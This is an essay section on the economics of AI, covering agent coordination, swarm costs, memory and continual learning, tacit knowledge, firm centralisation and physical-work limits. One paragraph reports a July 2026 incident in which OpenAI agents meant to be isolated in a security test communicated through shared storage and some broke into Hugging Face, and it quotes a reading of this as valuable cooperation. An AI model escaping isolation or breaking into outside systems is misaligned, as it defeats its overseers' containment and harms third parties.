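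Improvements in AI's skill and in its coordination can also displace people at different speeds. For this comparison, Imas and colleagues raise the value of staying out of work to 1. In one calculation, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while skill rises from 3 to 3.4, and a firm that employs both people and AI gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to none. In another, skill stays at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80. Specialist employment stays at twelve, with no early decline to warn of what is coming, until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI firms then become cheaper than human firms, and specialist employment drops to zero at once.

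A firm's growth can also reinforce itself. When AI coordinates better than people, a growing firm has reason to use more AI, which raises its average coordination and makes further growth worthwhile. Past a certain point, firms shrink again because fewer agents can produce everything customers want. In one example, coordinators' wages rise at first because firms are getting larger, then fall. If firms had kept the same size and staff, those wages would have fallen throughout.

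Imas and colleagues describe their formula as "a little 'ad hoc'", and they present the results as consequences of assumptions rather than forecasts. Nobody has measured the 1.75 or the 0.75. The sudden drop to zero depends partly on every specialist having the same outside option, since people with different alternatives would leave at different times. The giant firm also needs unlimited chips at a fixed price, and they name regulation, capacity limits and competition among AI providers as likely obstacles. Skill doesn't affect the best firm size in their model because they write output as skill multiplied by a separate function of size. This is a reasonable simplification, but more skilled agents might also need less supervision.

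Early evidence fits the model only in part. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. They expect smaller firms when AI is skilled but coordinates poorly. But these startups also have a roughly 15% lower share of managers and entry-level workers, whereas the model suggests that people who coordinate should be especially valuable at this stage.

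### How well AI agents work together

Copies of a model have some advantages over human colleagues. They share the same training, can hand over an entire codebase and can work towards the same objective, so coordination above 1 is at least conceivable. Current measurements are far below 1. In the formula above, output in a large firm grows roughly as m^y, so Ord's exponents are a rough guide to AI's coordination. They range from 0.48 to 0.68, which would make the best team between two and five copies. They are also below the 0.78 that the example assumes for the average person.

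Teams of language models also fail often. In a 2025 study cited by Imas and colleagues, teams failed on 41–87% of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work, or checked the work badly. Single agents may fail on the same tasks, so these rates alone don't show that teams are worse.

Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared teams of agents with single agents across 180 set-ups. Teams did better when agents could work in parallel and worse when each step depended on the last. Fortune (2025) reports that on financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80% better than a single agent, and a team without one did 57% better. On planning tasks with sequential steps, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70%. Teams without coordination also amplified early errors up to 17.2 times.

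These comparisons can make teams look better than they are, because teams usually use more computing power. The Decoder describes a Stanford study that gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same amount of computing power and tested them on problems that require several steps of reasoning, using four models. The single agent almost always did best or tied for best. Teams are likely to do better on very long tasks, because models lose track of relevant details as the text they are processing grows, and dividing the work among several agents can avoid this.

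All these results predate the models of late 2026, and better organisation can change them a great deal. The software company Cursor had swarms build a copy of the database program SQLite from scratch. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. *Cursor Agent Swarms* lists what changed when the same model did the same task under the old and new arrangements:

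| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between agents' edits | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code in the final program | 64,305 | 9,908 |

In earlier runs, two planning agents sometimes designed the same feature in different places without detecting the duplication. Others had information about each other but blocked each other with competing edits. According to The Decoder, Cursor had the agents record decisions in shared design documents and link the code to them, and had a neutral agent resolve conflicts. These changes improved the system without changing the model's skill, so a benchmark that tests one copy would not have measured any of the improvement.

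In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches management, thinks AI will increasingly organise itself. He had expected people to design groups of agents much as they design companies. He now believes he was wrong, and that organising work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do". If so, coordination may improve along with general skill, and forecasters will have less need to track it separately.

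Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, is more cautious. Imas and colleagues cite a September interview in which he attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents' ability to work for a long time. He said that agents trained together easily settle into working independently. A large swarm can produce a result without much cooperation among its members, and this may be true of the 10,000 agents that many people credit with OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem.

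In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began cooperating without being asked to. They were supposed to be isolated during a security test, but they found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Clark takes this as a sign that groups of agents can achieve more than the sum of their parts. Imas and colleagues classify it as a coordination failure, because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test was scored and neglected their assigned tasks. Both readings seem right. The agents cooperated well, but an employer also needs them to cooperate on the tasks it assigns.

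### Computing power as a common currency

The same chips can run more copies, run them faster or let one copy reason for longer, so a forecaster may need to project only computing power. This is a serious objection to counting machine properties separately. It would hold if a given amount of computing power produced about the same output however a company used it.

Ord's results give one exchange rate. His four-agent swarm used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, but each agent handled only half as many, so the job could take half the time. In general, *N* agents need 1/N^λ of the time and N^(1 − λ) times the tokens. The vendor Doubleword charges $4 per million output tokens for the model Kimi K2.6. At that price, a job that takes one agent 10 million output tokens would cost:

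| Agents | Time, compared with one agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $40 |
| 4 | 39–51% | $62–82 |
| 10 | 21–33% | $84–132 |
| 100 | 4–11% | $175–438 |

The ranges come from Ord's two exponents. The calculation ignores the cost of input and assumes that Kimi K2.6 would coordinate as well as the agents in his data. The value of speed depends on the customer's deadline, which a curve for computing power doesn't include. A bank with a system outage would pay $400 to finish in a tenth of the time, but a company with a month to spare would choose the single agent.

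A language model produces each token after the one before, so extra chips can speed up a single copy only to some extent. A hundred times as many chips won't make it a hundred times as fast. The main way to save a very large amount of time is therefore to run many agents at once, which works only when the job can be divided among them.

On some jobs a swarm is cheaper as well as faster. Doubleword estimates that its swarm spent about $6.70 on a large reading job that would have cost about $1,800 with a single agent. The single agent had to reprocess the record of its earlier work at every step. If an agent reads 100 documents and rereads all the earlier ones each time, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 documents' worth of text. Ten agents with ten documents each process 550 in total. Doubleword sells this kind of service, and it projected the $1,800 from a run that had covered only about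 7% of the material, so the ratio may be exaggerated. But the arithmetic is sound for long jobs made up of unrelated parts. More usually, several agents use more tokens than one. Epoch AI reports that the multi-agent version of Claude's research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

Running more copies of a model can sometimes make up for the model's lack of skill. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem and a computer can check the result, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts raise it only to 0.01%, and a better model would help far more. Copies of the same model will usually do worse than these figures because their attempts aren't fully independent. Without a reliable way to check answers, extra attempts mostly produce more answers for someone to sort through.

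*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that swarms of agents add much more speed than intelligence. It finds that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. It also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 60%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experiments need scarce chips of their own and may also have become larger or better. But it does show that token counts can greatly overstate how much work gets done.

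Developers can also use computing power to make models more skilled through training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. Training can still be cheaper, because a developer pays for it once but pays for longer answers every time. If the extra training costs $10 billion and the alternative adds $10 to each job, training is cheaper after a billion jobs. The better way to increase skill therefore depends on how many copies people will run, so forecasters need to estimate that number to predict how skilled models will become.

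In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that recent progress has come mostly from using more computation for each answer. To the extent that he is right, developers must divide the same chips between making each copy more skilled and running more copies. A developer that doubles the reasoning behind each answer can run half as many copies on its existing hardware, so a forecaster who extrapolates from both today's best scores and today's number of copies is counting the same chips twice.

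## Memory and sensing

AI greatly exceeds people in some kinds of memory but barely has the kind that lets workers improve with experience, so a forecaster needs to know which kind the work requires. When a company starts a thousand copies of a model, every copy begins with the same knowledge, and after a day of dealing with different customers, usually none is better at the job. A thousand new employees would know far less on their first day, but most would be noticeably better after six months.

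### Three kinds of memory

Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training. It is held in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust until the model performs well. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes this knowledge as far more than a human could acquire. No person could read more than a tiny fraction of a leading model's training text in a lifetime.

The working view, which developers call the context window, is everything a model can take into account at once. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) puts it at 200,000 to a million tokens, or a few hundred to a couple of thousand pages. That is much more than anyone can keep in mind, but it is small next to a company's records. An office worker who reads and writes 5,000 words a day gets through about 1.5 million tokens a year, so even a million-token window could not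 hold all of that worker's text for the year. Developers work around this limit by having the system search a larger store and load only what looks relevant.

Kept learning is whatever carries over from one job to the next. Developers freeze a model's weights when they deploy it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so correcting the model in a chat doesn't change its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes changing the model from looking up saved text, which is how a chatbot recalls someone's name. Written notes can still be very useful. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that write down skills in plain language and reload them for later tasks, while the model stays frozen.

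Developers have good reasons to freeze a model when they deploy it. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach an unfrozen model to be racist, and that even well-meant updates could make it forget its original training. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that companies want to be able to audit a model and undo its changes before they let it alter itself.

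### The burden of knowledge

Stored knowledge matters economically because people take so long to acquire it. Each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new, so they study for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in bigger teams. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge, and in 2009 he reported signs of all three trends among US inventors.

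Specialists can miss ideas that combine distant fields. Suppose a science has 100 specialisms and a researcher has time in a career to master two. Each researcher then covers one of 4,950 possible pairs. Teams cover more, but only through conversations between people who each understand part of the problem. A model that has learned all 100 specialisms covers every pair. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this kind of recombination alone to create enormous value.

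Somebody still has to find out which combinations work. If one pair in a hundred leads to something useful, there are about 50 good ideas among 4,900 dead ends. A computer can rule out dead ends in mathematics overnight, but in materials science each one might take a month in the laboratory. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect growth across the whole economy to depend on how much AI output people can check.

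Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2025 on a field experiment in which 776 Procter & Gamble professionals spent a day developing product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Judges rated the work of pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations above that of individuals without AI, and the work of individuals with AI 0.37 above the same baseline. Without AI, research staff favoured technical proposals and commercial staff favoured commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced a similar balance of the two. AI seems to have supplied much of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. The judges saw only proposals, so the experiment can't show whether the products would have sold.

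A chatbot's wide knowledge can also make experts less dependent on one another. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) predicts that chatbots will eliminate comparative advantages based on differences in knowledge. If two accountants differ only in which tax questions they can answer, neither has a reason to hire the other once both can ask a chatbot. Both are better off, but GDP may understate the gain because a nearly free answer has replaced a paid one.

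### Regularities too complex to state

Smith uses the term "cloud law" for a pattern that machines can use but nobody can write down. Smith's main example is ordinary language. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind it and made little progress, and nobody can fully explain how language models produce it. Smith suspects that plasma, turbulence or even economies might have similar patterns, and that machines could help control these systems before people understand them.

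People would easily miss such patterns because so many settings can interact. A dye works with 50 adjustable settings has 1,225 pairs that might affect each other, and 19,600 groups of three. If the colour depends slightly on hundreds of these interactions, no chemist could state the rule, but a model might learn it. The model would need a lot of data, though. At two batches a day, the plant would take about 20 months to produce as many batches as there are pairs.

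Smith attributes this ability to the amount of data a computer can hold in working memory, but his own example suggests that it comes from stored knowledge. Language models learned the patterns of speech in training and store them in their weights. The same is true of protein structure prediction, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example of patterns that no human could feasibly list. Forecasters estimating how many cloud laws AI will find should therefore pay more attention to the supply of training data than to the size of context windows.

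A reader of Smith's essay objected that engineers already use simple feedback to control many systems without detailed laws. A thermostat, for example, works without a theory of the house it heats. The reader thought AI had added only marginal benefits, such as some help with fusion reactors. Smith replied by asking why simple feedback rules had never been able to simulate natural language. That is a good answer for language, but it doesn't show how many industrial processes are more like language than like heating a house. There seems to be no estimate of this, so forecasters can't yet quantify the possible gain from cloud laws.

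### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that large companies struggle to get humanlike work out of AI in large part because models don't retain what they learn. Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, has probably spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for it. He rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts, and could not get them to improve the way his human editors had. If he rewrote a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions were better, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

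Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. If AI progress had stopped in June 2025, he would have expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear.

Patel expects a huge jump in AI's value once models can learn on the job, because copies could pool what they learn. One system would then be practising every job in the economy at once. He thinks it might quickly become effectively a superintelligence, even without better algorithms.

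The value of pooling depends on how much of one workplace's experience is useful in another. Suppose each doubling of experience cuts the cost of a job by 20%, and copies of a system work in 10,000 offices for a year. Each office then benefits from its own year of experience plus some fraction of the other offices' 9,999 years.

| Share of experience that transfers | Useful experience | Cost per job, compared with no pooling |
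|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 0.1% | 11 years | 46% |
| 1% | 101 years | 23% |
| 10% | 1,001 years | 11% |
| All | 10,000 years | 5% |

These figures are invented, and real learning curves would probably flatten long before the last row. Still, with so many copies, even a little transfer between them could be worth a lot. The biggest obstacle might be commercial, since a bank won't want its rivals' AI systems to learn from its own.

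In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Patel could have got much further by giving the models examples of his past edits, building better tools and training a model for the work. He points out that society spends years training people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and few companies have put comparable effort into preparing an AI for one job. This is a fair criticism of Patel's experiment, but if every small business needs a team of engineers to teach its AI, AI's inability to learn easily is still slowing adoption.

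The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees the gap between AI and human learning as a matter of degree. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Developers can also compensate with much more data. Greenblatt adds that if efficient learning needs a lot of computing power, achieving it might not lead to superintelligence so quickly.

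Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Their disagreement about memory is therefore partly a disagreement about general intelligence. If Kokotajlo is right, smarter models will soon fix the memory problem, and forecasters won't need a separate long-term curve for memory.

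In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel later pointed to the money AI companies spend on a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using Excel. He reasons that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But practice could be worth paying for even if models learned well at work, because a model that has practised makes fewer mistakes with real customers.

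### How well notes substitute for learning

*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer context windows will become quite a useful substitute for continual learning over 2026 and 2027, without any theoretical breakthrough. The test results from 2026 only partly support this.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much systems improved with experience, separately from their initial capability. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems with dedicated memory software did worse than systems that kept earlier work in their context window. A large context window can therefore partly make up for the lack of continual learning, at least until the record of past work no longer fits.

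*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 expert-written tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. Later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

These low scores don't necessarily mean that the system failed to learn. A system that passed 75% of the levels it reached would finish 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵) and pass 46% of all levels, because each failure also rules out the levels above it. Those figures are very close to the actual results. A system with a steady error rate could get these scores even if it remembered everything, so Asawa and colleagues' measure of improvement is more informative about memory.

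Neither benchmark measures output at a real employer. No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared workers using an AI system with lasting memory to workers using the same system without it.

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies narrower systems using five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The prediction model had to learn new configurations without forgetting older ones still in operation, and without access to all the old sensor data, because factories often produce too much to keep. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as a separate model for each configuration, though this does not show how much Bosch's actual maintenance spending changed. The result fits Gradient Flow's guess that models will first update their own weights in valuable, high-volume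 work with clear feedback.

### The know-how at Zeiss

The Bosch model learned from machines. Smith hopes that AI will also learn from the people who run them. His main example is Zeiss, a German lens maker that makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. These mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall.

According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain how the company does it. The know-how consists of many small techniques spread across many employees, who may not notice that they use them. He argues that this is why rivals haven't been able to steal it. Tacit knowledge also protects China's lead in refining rare earths, where its companies have had four decades to accumulate tricks for separating similar metals cheaply.

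Smith proposes that American refiners equip workers with smart glasses and gloves, put sensors throughout their plants, and have AI suggest small changes to the process. Many of the changes would fail, but the plant would adopt the ones that worked and quickly try more. This could help lagging firms catch up sooner and leading firms improve faster. The AI would need to handle far more data than an engineer can, but it wouldn't need to be cleverer.

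This argument has a gap. An American refiner's recordings would contain American know-how, which isn't good enough. The leading firm has the valuable recordings and a strong incentive not to share them. A lagging firm can therefore catch up by running experiments faster or by using an AI supplier that learns from both firms, but not just by filming its own staff.

If lagging firms did catch up, the result would be a one-time rise in productivity, though perhaps a large one. Suppose half of an industry's workers produce 100 units each and the other half produce 60. Closing half the gap would raise the average from 80 to 90, an increase of 12.5%, or about 1.2% a year over ten years.

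Another of Smith's readers objected that recordings show what people do but not why they do it. A refinery worker who taps a pipe before opening a valve may be listening for a blockage, or may just be tapping out of habit. Smith conceded that his essay was speculative, and replied that AI can take in vast amounts of information and notice details that people miss. That doesn't really answer the objection, because more detail about the tapping still wouldn't show why the worker does it.

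The experiments Smith proposes are a better answer. The plant can have workers tap the pipe on some days and not on others, then compare the results. This takes time, however clever the AI is. If a habit raises yield by 1% and batches normally vary by about 5%, the plant needs roughly 800 batches to detect the effect by the usual statistical standards. It can test several habits at once, and a good model could pick the most promising ones to test, but the plant still has to make the batches.

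Workers may also have reason not to cooperate. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who correct an AI system produce the data that later allows it to replace them. Experts as a group would gain by withholding what they know, but each expects someone else to sell similar knowledge, so they all sell. The pressure to sell is weaker at Zeiss, where a small group of employees could hold out for a high price because few outsiders have similar knowledge to sell.

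The best field evidence on capturing know-how comes from customer support, where the recordings already exist as text. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond covered 5,172 support agents at one company, some of whom got an AI assistant trained on past conversations, with particular emphasis on what the best agents did. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. New and less skilled agents gained most. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

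So AI can pass on know-how that nobody has written out as rules, at least within one company and in work done by typing. There seems to be no comparable trial from 2025 or 2026 of glasses, gloves or factory sensors, and no study showing that a lagging manufacturer used them to catch up with a leader. For now, the Zeiss argument is a plausible hypothesis.

### Who runs the firm

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is spread among people on the spot, who can't pass it all to a planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that if AI can record this local knowledge and process it centrally, control should become more centralized in individual firms and perhaps in whole economies.

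Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can cover everything, so how hard people work on the business depends partly on what they would have if the relationship broke down. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone, which gives her a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them.

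Two numbers decide which arrangement is better. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how much more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value that she could get alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model divides profits according to what each party adds, averaged over every order in which the three could join. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more if

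λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, coordination has to make her effort 1.6 times as valuable.

This comparison applies only if headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If it can't, as in Hayek's case, a café is useless to headquarters without its manager, coordination adds nothing to her incentive, and local ownership is always better. AI that records local knowledge makes it available to headquarters.

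Headquarters also has to process the information. With *N* cafés, of which it can handle only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and the same α, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by 6.0 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100. In this model, a larger working view and better search raise *K*, and so change who should own the cafés even if the AI is no better at running any single café.

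Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. A forecast of GDP alone would not show these changes, just as it would not show a restaurant chain buying out small owners. These changes matter to the people involved because an owner who becomes an employee has less bargaining power and less reason to build up skills.

The evidence so far is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and give out samples. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Many things besides computers changed in retail over those decades, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. Their example of AI running a business is a small online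 shop that Anthropic put Claude in charge of, which failed to make a profit.

They also give three reasons why control might stay local: AI does worse in rare situations with little data, some decisions can't wait for a signal from far away, and laws may require a person to decide.

Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while the manual already sets out many of the local decisions. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a parent company. Goldfarb sees the Procter & Gamble result, in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, as an early sign that people will need large organisations less.

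Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move in this direction, but expect central control to win where coordination matters a lot. That seems right for a delivery network, where every route affects the others, but much less clear for restaurants. Their model also leaves out the company that supplies the AI. If one supplier learns from every café and sells the results to all of them, it could gain power over both owners and head offices. Goldfarb expects competition between AI developers to limit that power if several good models remain available.

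## Embodiment and the limits set by physical work

An AI system that has learned everything a café's staff know still cannot carry a plate without embodiment, such as control of a robot. Forecasters who expect limited gains from AI often argue that physical work will limit everything else. Their opponents expect AI to run robots that build more robots, which would remove that limit.

### A model with two sectors

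Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, start from the two-input production function and let workers move between the two inputs. Their intelligence sector covers work that people can do virtually, and their physical sector covers work that must be done in person, including surgery and classroom teaching as well as bricklaying.

With their baseline weights, the model is

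- physical output: P = (0.7·K^ρ + 0.3·β^ρ)^(1/ρ)
- intelligence output: I = (a^(1−r)·A^r + (1 − a)^(1−r)·(1 − β)^r)^(0.94/r)
- total output: Y = (0.2·P^ρ + 0.8·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is physical capital, A is AI capital (roughly, effective compute), *a* is the share of intelligence tasks that AI does, and β is the share of workers in the physical sector. Workers are identical and move to whichever sector pays more, so both sectors end up paying the same wage.

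| Parameter | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between physical and intelligence output | 0.6 (ρ = −0.67) | Capital and labour in US manufacturing |
| Elasticity between physical capital and labour | 0.6 | The same |
| Elasticity between intelligence tasks | 2.2 (r = 0.55) | Substitution between similar traded goods |
| Returns to scale in intelligence | 0.94 | Professional services |
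| Physical capital, K | 1.38 | 4.6 units for each of the 30% of workers in physical jobs |
| AI capital, A | 9 | Set high enough to make AI plentiful |
| Weight of capital in the physical sector | 0.7 | Set to illustrate a rise and fall in wages |
| Weight of physical output in the total | 0.2 | Set to illustrate a rise and fall in wages |

Kording and Marinescu chose the weights in the last two rows to produce the wage path they wanted to illustrate, so the path is not evidence of how wages will actually move.

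### Why returns to intelligence level off

Suppose AI already does every intelligence task and everyone works in the physical sector. With physical capital fixed, total output is then

Y = (0.173 + 0.8·I^ρ)^(−1.5)

The 0.173 comes from physical output and doesn't change. The other term shrinks towards zero as AI capital grows, because ρ is negative. The table gives the formula's results for larger amounts of AI capital.

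| AI capital | Intelligence term | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.202 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 0.048 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 100 times as much | 0.011 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

The first tenfold increase more than doubles output, and all further increases combined raise it by less than another 50%. Wages rise faster than output because human physical labor is now one of the scarce inputs. In this model, the limit on growth is good for workers, as long as robots can't do the physical work.

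Kording and Marinescu offer several kinds of evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Two future Nobel laureates failed to qualify for a famous study of gifted children because their IQ scores were too low. Research productivity has been falling by 8–10% a year, and computers never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth. This evidence fits the model, but it doesn't measure the elasticity between the two sectors, and it could have other explanations. For example, research could be getting harder because people have already found the easy ideas rather than because laboratories are scarce.

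### Why wages can rise and then fall

Before AI has taken over every intelligence task, each further step of automation has two effects on wages. It raises intelligence output, which makes physical workers more productive. It also pushes workers out of the intelligence sector, so more of them share the same trucks, kitchens and tools. At the baseline values, the wage formula simplifies to

wage = 0.06·(Y/β)^(5/3)

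Wages therefore rise when output grows by a larger percentage than the physical sector's share of workers, and fall when it grows by a smaller one. Kording and Marinescu show the path as a graph. Solving their equations gives the numbers, with AI capital and physical capital both fixed:

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1.0 | 100 |
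| 10% | 43% | 2.8 | 129 |
| 30% | 60% | 3.9 | 134 |
| 50% | 71% | 4.6 | 131 |
| 70% | 81% | 5.2 | 126 |
| 90% | 92% | 5.6 | 116 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 107 |

In the model, wages peak when AI does about 30% of intelligence tasks, then fall by a fifth. Output nearly triples in the first step because the model starts with a large stock of unused AI, unlike any real economy.

The calibration has a more serious problem. Kording and Marinescu suggest that computers had already automated around 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. At 14%, the model puts 47% of workers in physical jobs, although Kording and Marinescu set its physical capital by assuming that 30% work there. It also implies that most of the wage gain has already happened. Wages would rise another 2% from that point, then fall to 18% below where they started. I would not be reassured or alarmed by either number. The model shows that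 early gains can reverse, but Kording writes in *Intelligence saturation* that the rise and fall "isn't a prediction".

The model does suggest something to watch. At the baseline elasticities, automation can't lower wages unless the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls. (The version for general readers, by Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, has this backwards and says the share must rise.)

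The fall in wages also depends on AI capital staying fixed. In other simulations, Kording and Marinescu let AI take over all intelligence tasks in five years while its capital grows. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages climb quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, they climb more slowly. With the same two-year doubling but an elasticity of 1.33, wages fall before full automation, but afterward they recover and can grow without limit. More physical capital helps too, since it gives displaced office workers something to work with.

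### How much depends on the elasticity

Kording and Marinescu borrowed the elasticity of 0.6 from factories because nobody has measured it for intelligence and physical work. They also tried 0.5 and roughly 0.9. Solving the model for those values gives:

| Elasticity | Output after full automation | Wage after full automation | Highest possible output per unit of physical output |
|---|---|---|---|
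| 0.5 | 5.1 times | +27% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5.8 times | +7% | 11 |
| About 0.9 | 6.9 times | −37% | Millions |

The middle columns compare full automation with none. A higher elasticity is better for output and worse for wages, because customers can more easily switch from what physical workers make to something virtual.

The last column assumes unlimited AI. At an elasticity of 0.9, output still has a ceiling, but it is so high that no economy would ever get near it. The leveling off of returns to intelligence matters only if the elasticity is well below one, which the available evidence doesn't establish.

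### How much work needs a body?

For Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in the O*NET database, and it labeled 34% of them as tasks people could do from home with a computer. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in this group. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman had estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs, which pay 46% of wages, entirely from home. Barnett suspects that the earlier estimate is higher because it reflects the lower standards of the pandemic, when doctors might see patients by video because the alternative was not seeing them at all.

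Kording and Marinescu put 30% in physical work, which leaves 70% for the intelligence sector, twice Barnett's share. Part of the difference comes from how Kording and Marinescu measure physical work. They define teaching as physical, but their measure is whether people need their feet or legs, and they check the result against the share who don't use keyboards. Most teachers use keyboards, so that check leaves them out of the physical sector. Their definition would probably give a physical sector well above 30%.

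Barnett then put remote and in-person work into a production function of the same type, with a weight of 34% on remote work. He assumed that AI multiplies remote labour by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced people move to in-person work. He reports that GDP roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at 10. Running his formula for more values shows where the difference arises:

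| Elasticity | GDP with 100 times the remote labour | GDP with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.6 | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 240 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 300 times |

Raising the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work from 0.6 to 4 turns a large one-time gain into something unprecedented, while raising it from 4 to 10 hardly matters. When the elasticity is below one, what happens to the displaced workers matters more than how much AI there is. At 0.5, GDP rises to 1.5 times its old level if none of them find in-person work, and to 2.3 times if they all do.

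Barnett thinks high values of the elasticity are more likely. About a third of US workers went remote in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and people leaving the workforce may have caused much of that drop. Fitting the formula to US data gave him an elasticity of 12.9, which he tells readers not to take seriously. Estimates for skilled and unskilled labour, which he uses as a stand-in, suggest about 4 after a correction for publication bias. His pessimistic limit of 0.5 comes from studies of how people substitute between food and other goods.

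The pandemic is weak evidence for the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work. The people who went home were the ones whose work was easiest to do there, so their experience is a poor guide to jobs like plumbing. Government spending also held up GDP. And the elasticity may not stay the same over a thousandfold change in the amount of remote work. At first, more remote work can replace a lot of in-person work, as when a bank replaces its branches with an app. Once the branches have closed, more banking software can't replace other physical work, such as rewiring a house. Skilled labour is also a poor proxy for remote work, since surgeons are skilled but have to be in the room, while many call-centre workers have no degree and could work anywhere.

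Even the low estimate, a doubling of GDP over ten years, means growth of about 7% a year. That is more than any of the economists who stress bottlenecks expect, and it requires no robots. Whether growth continues after that depends on what AI can do to the physical sector.

### Robots that build robots

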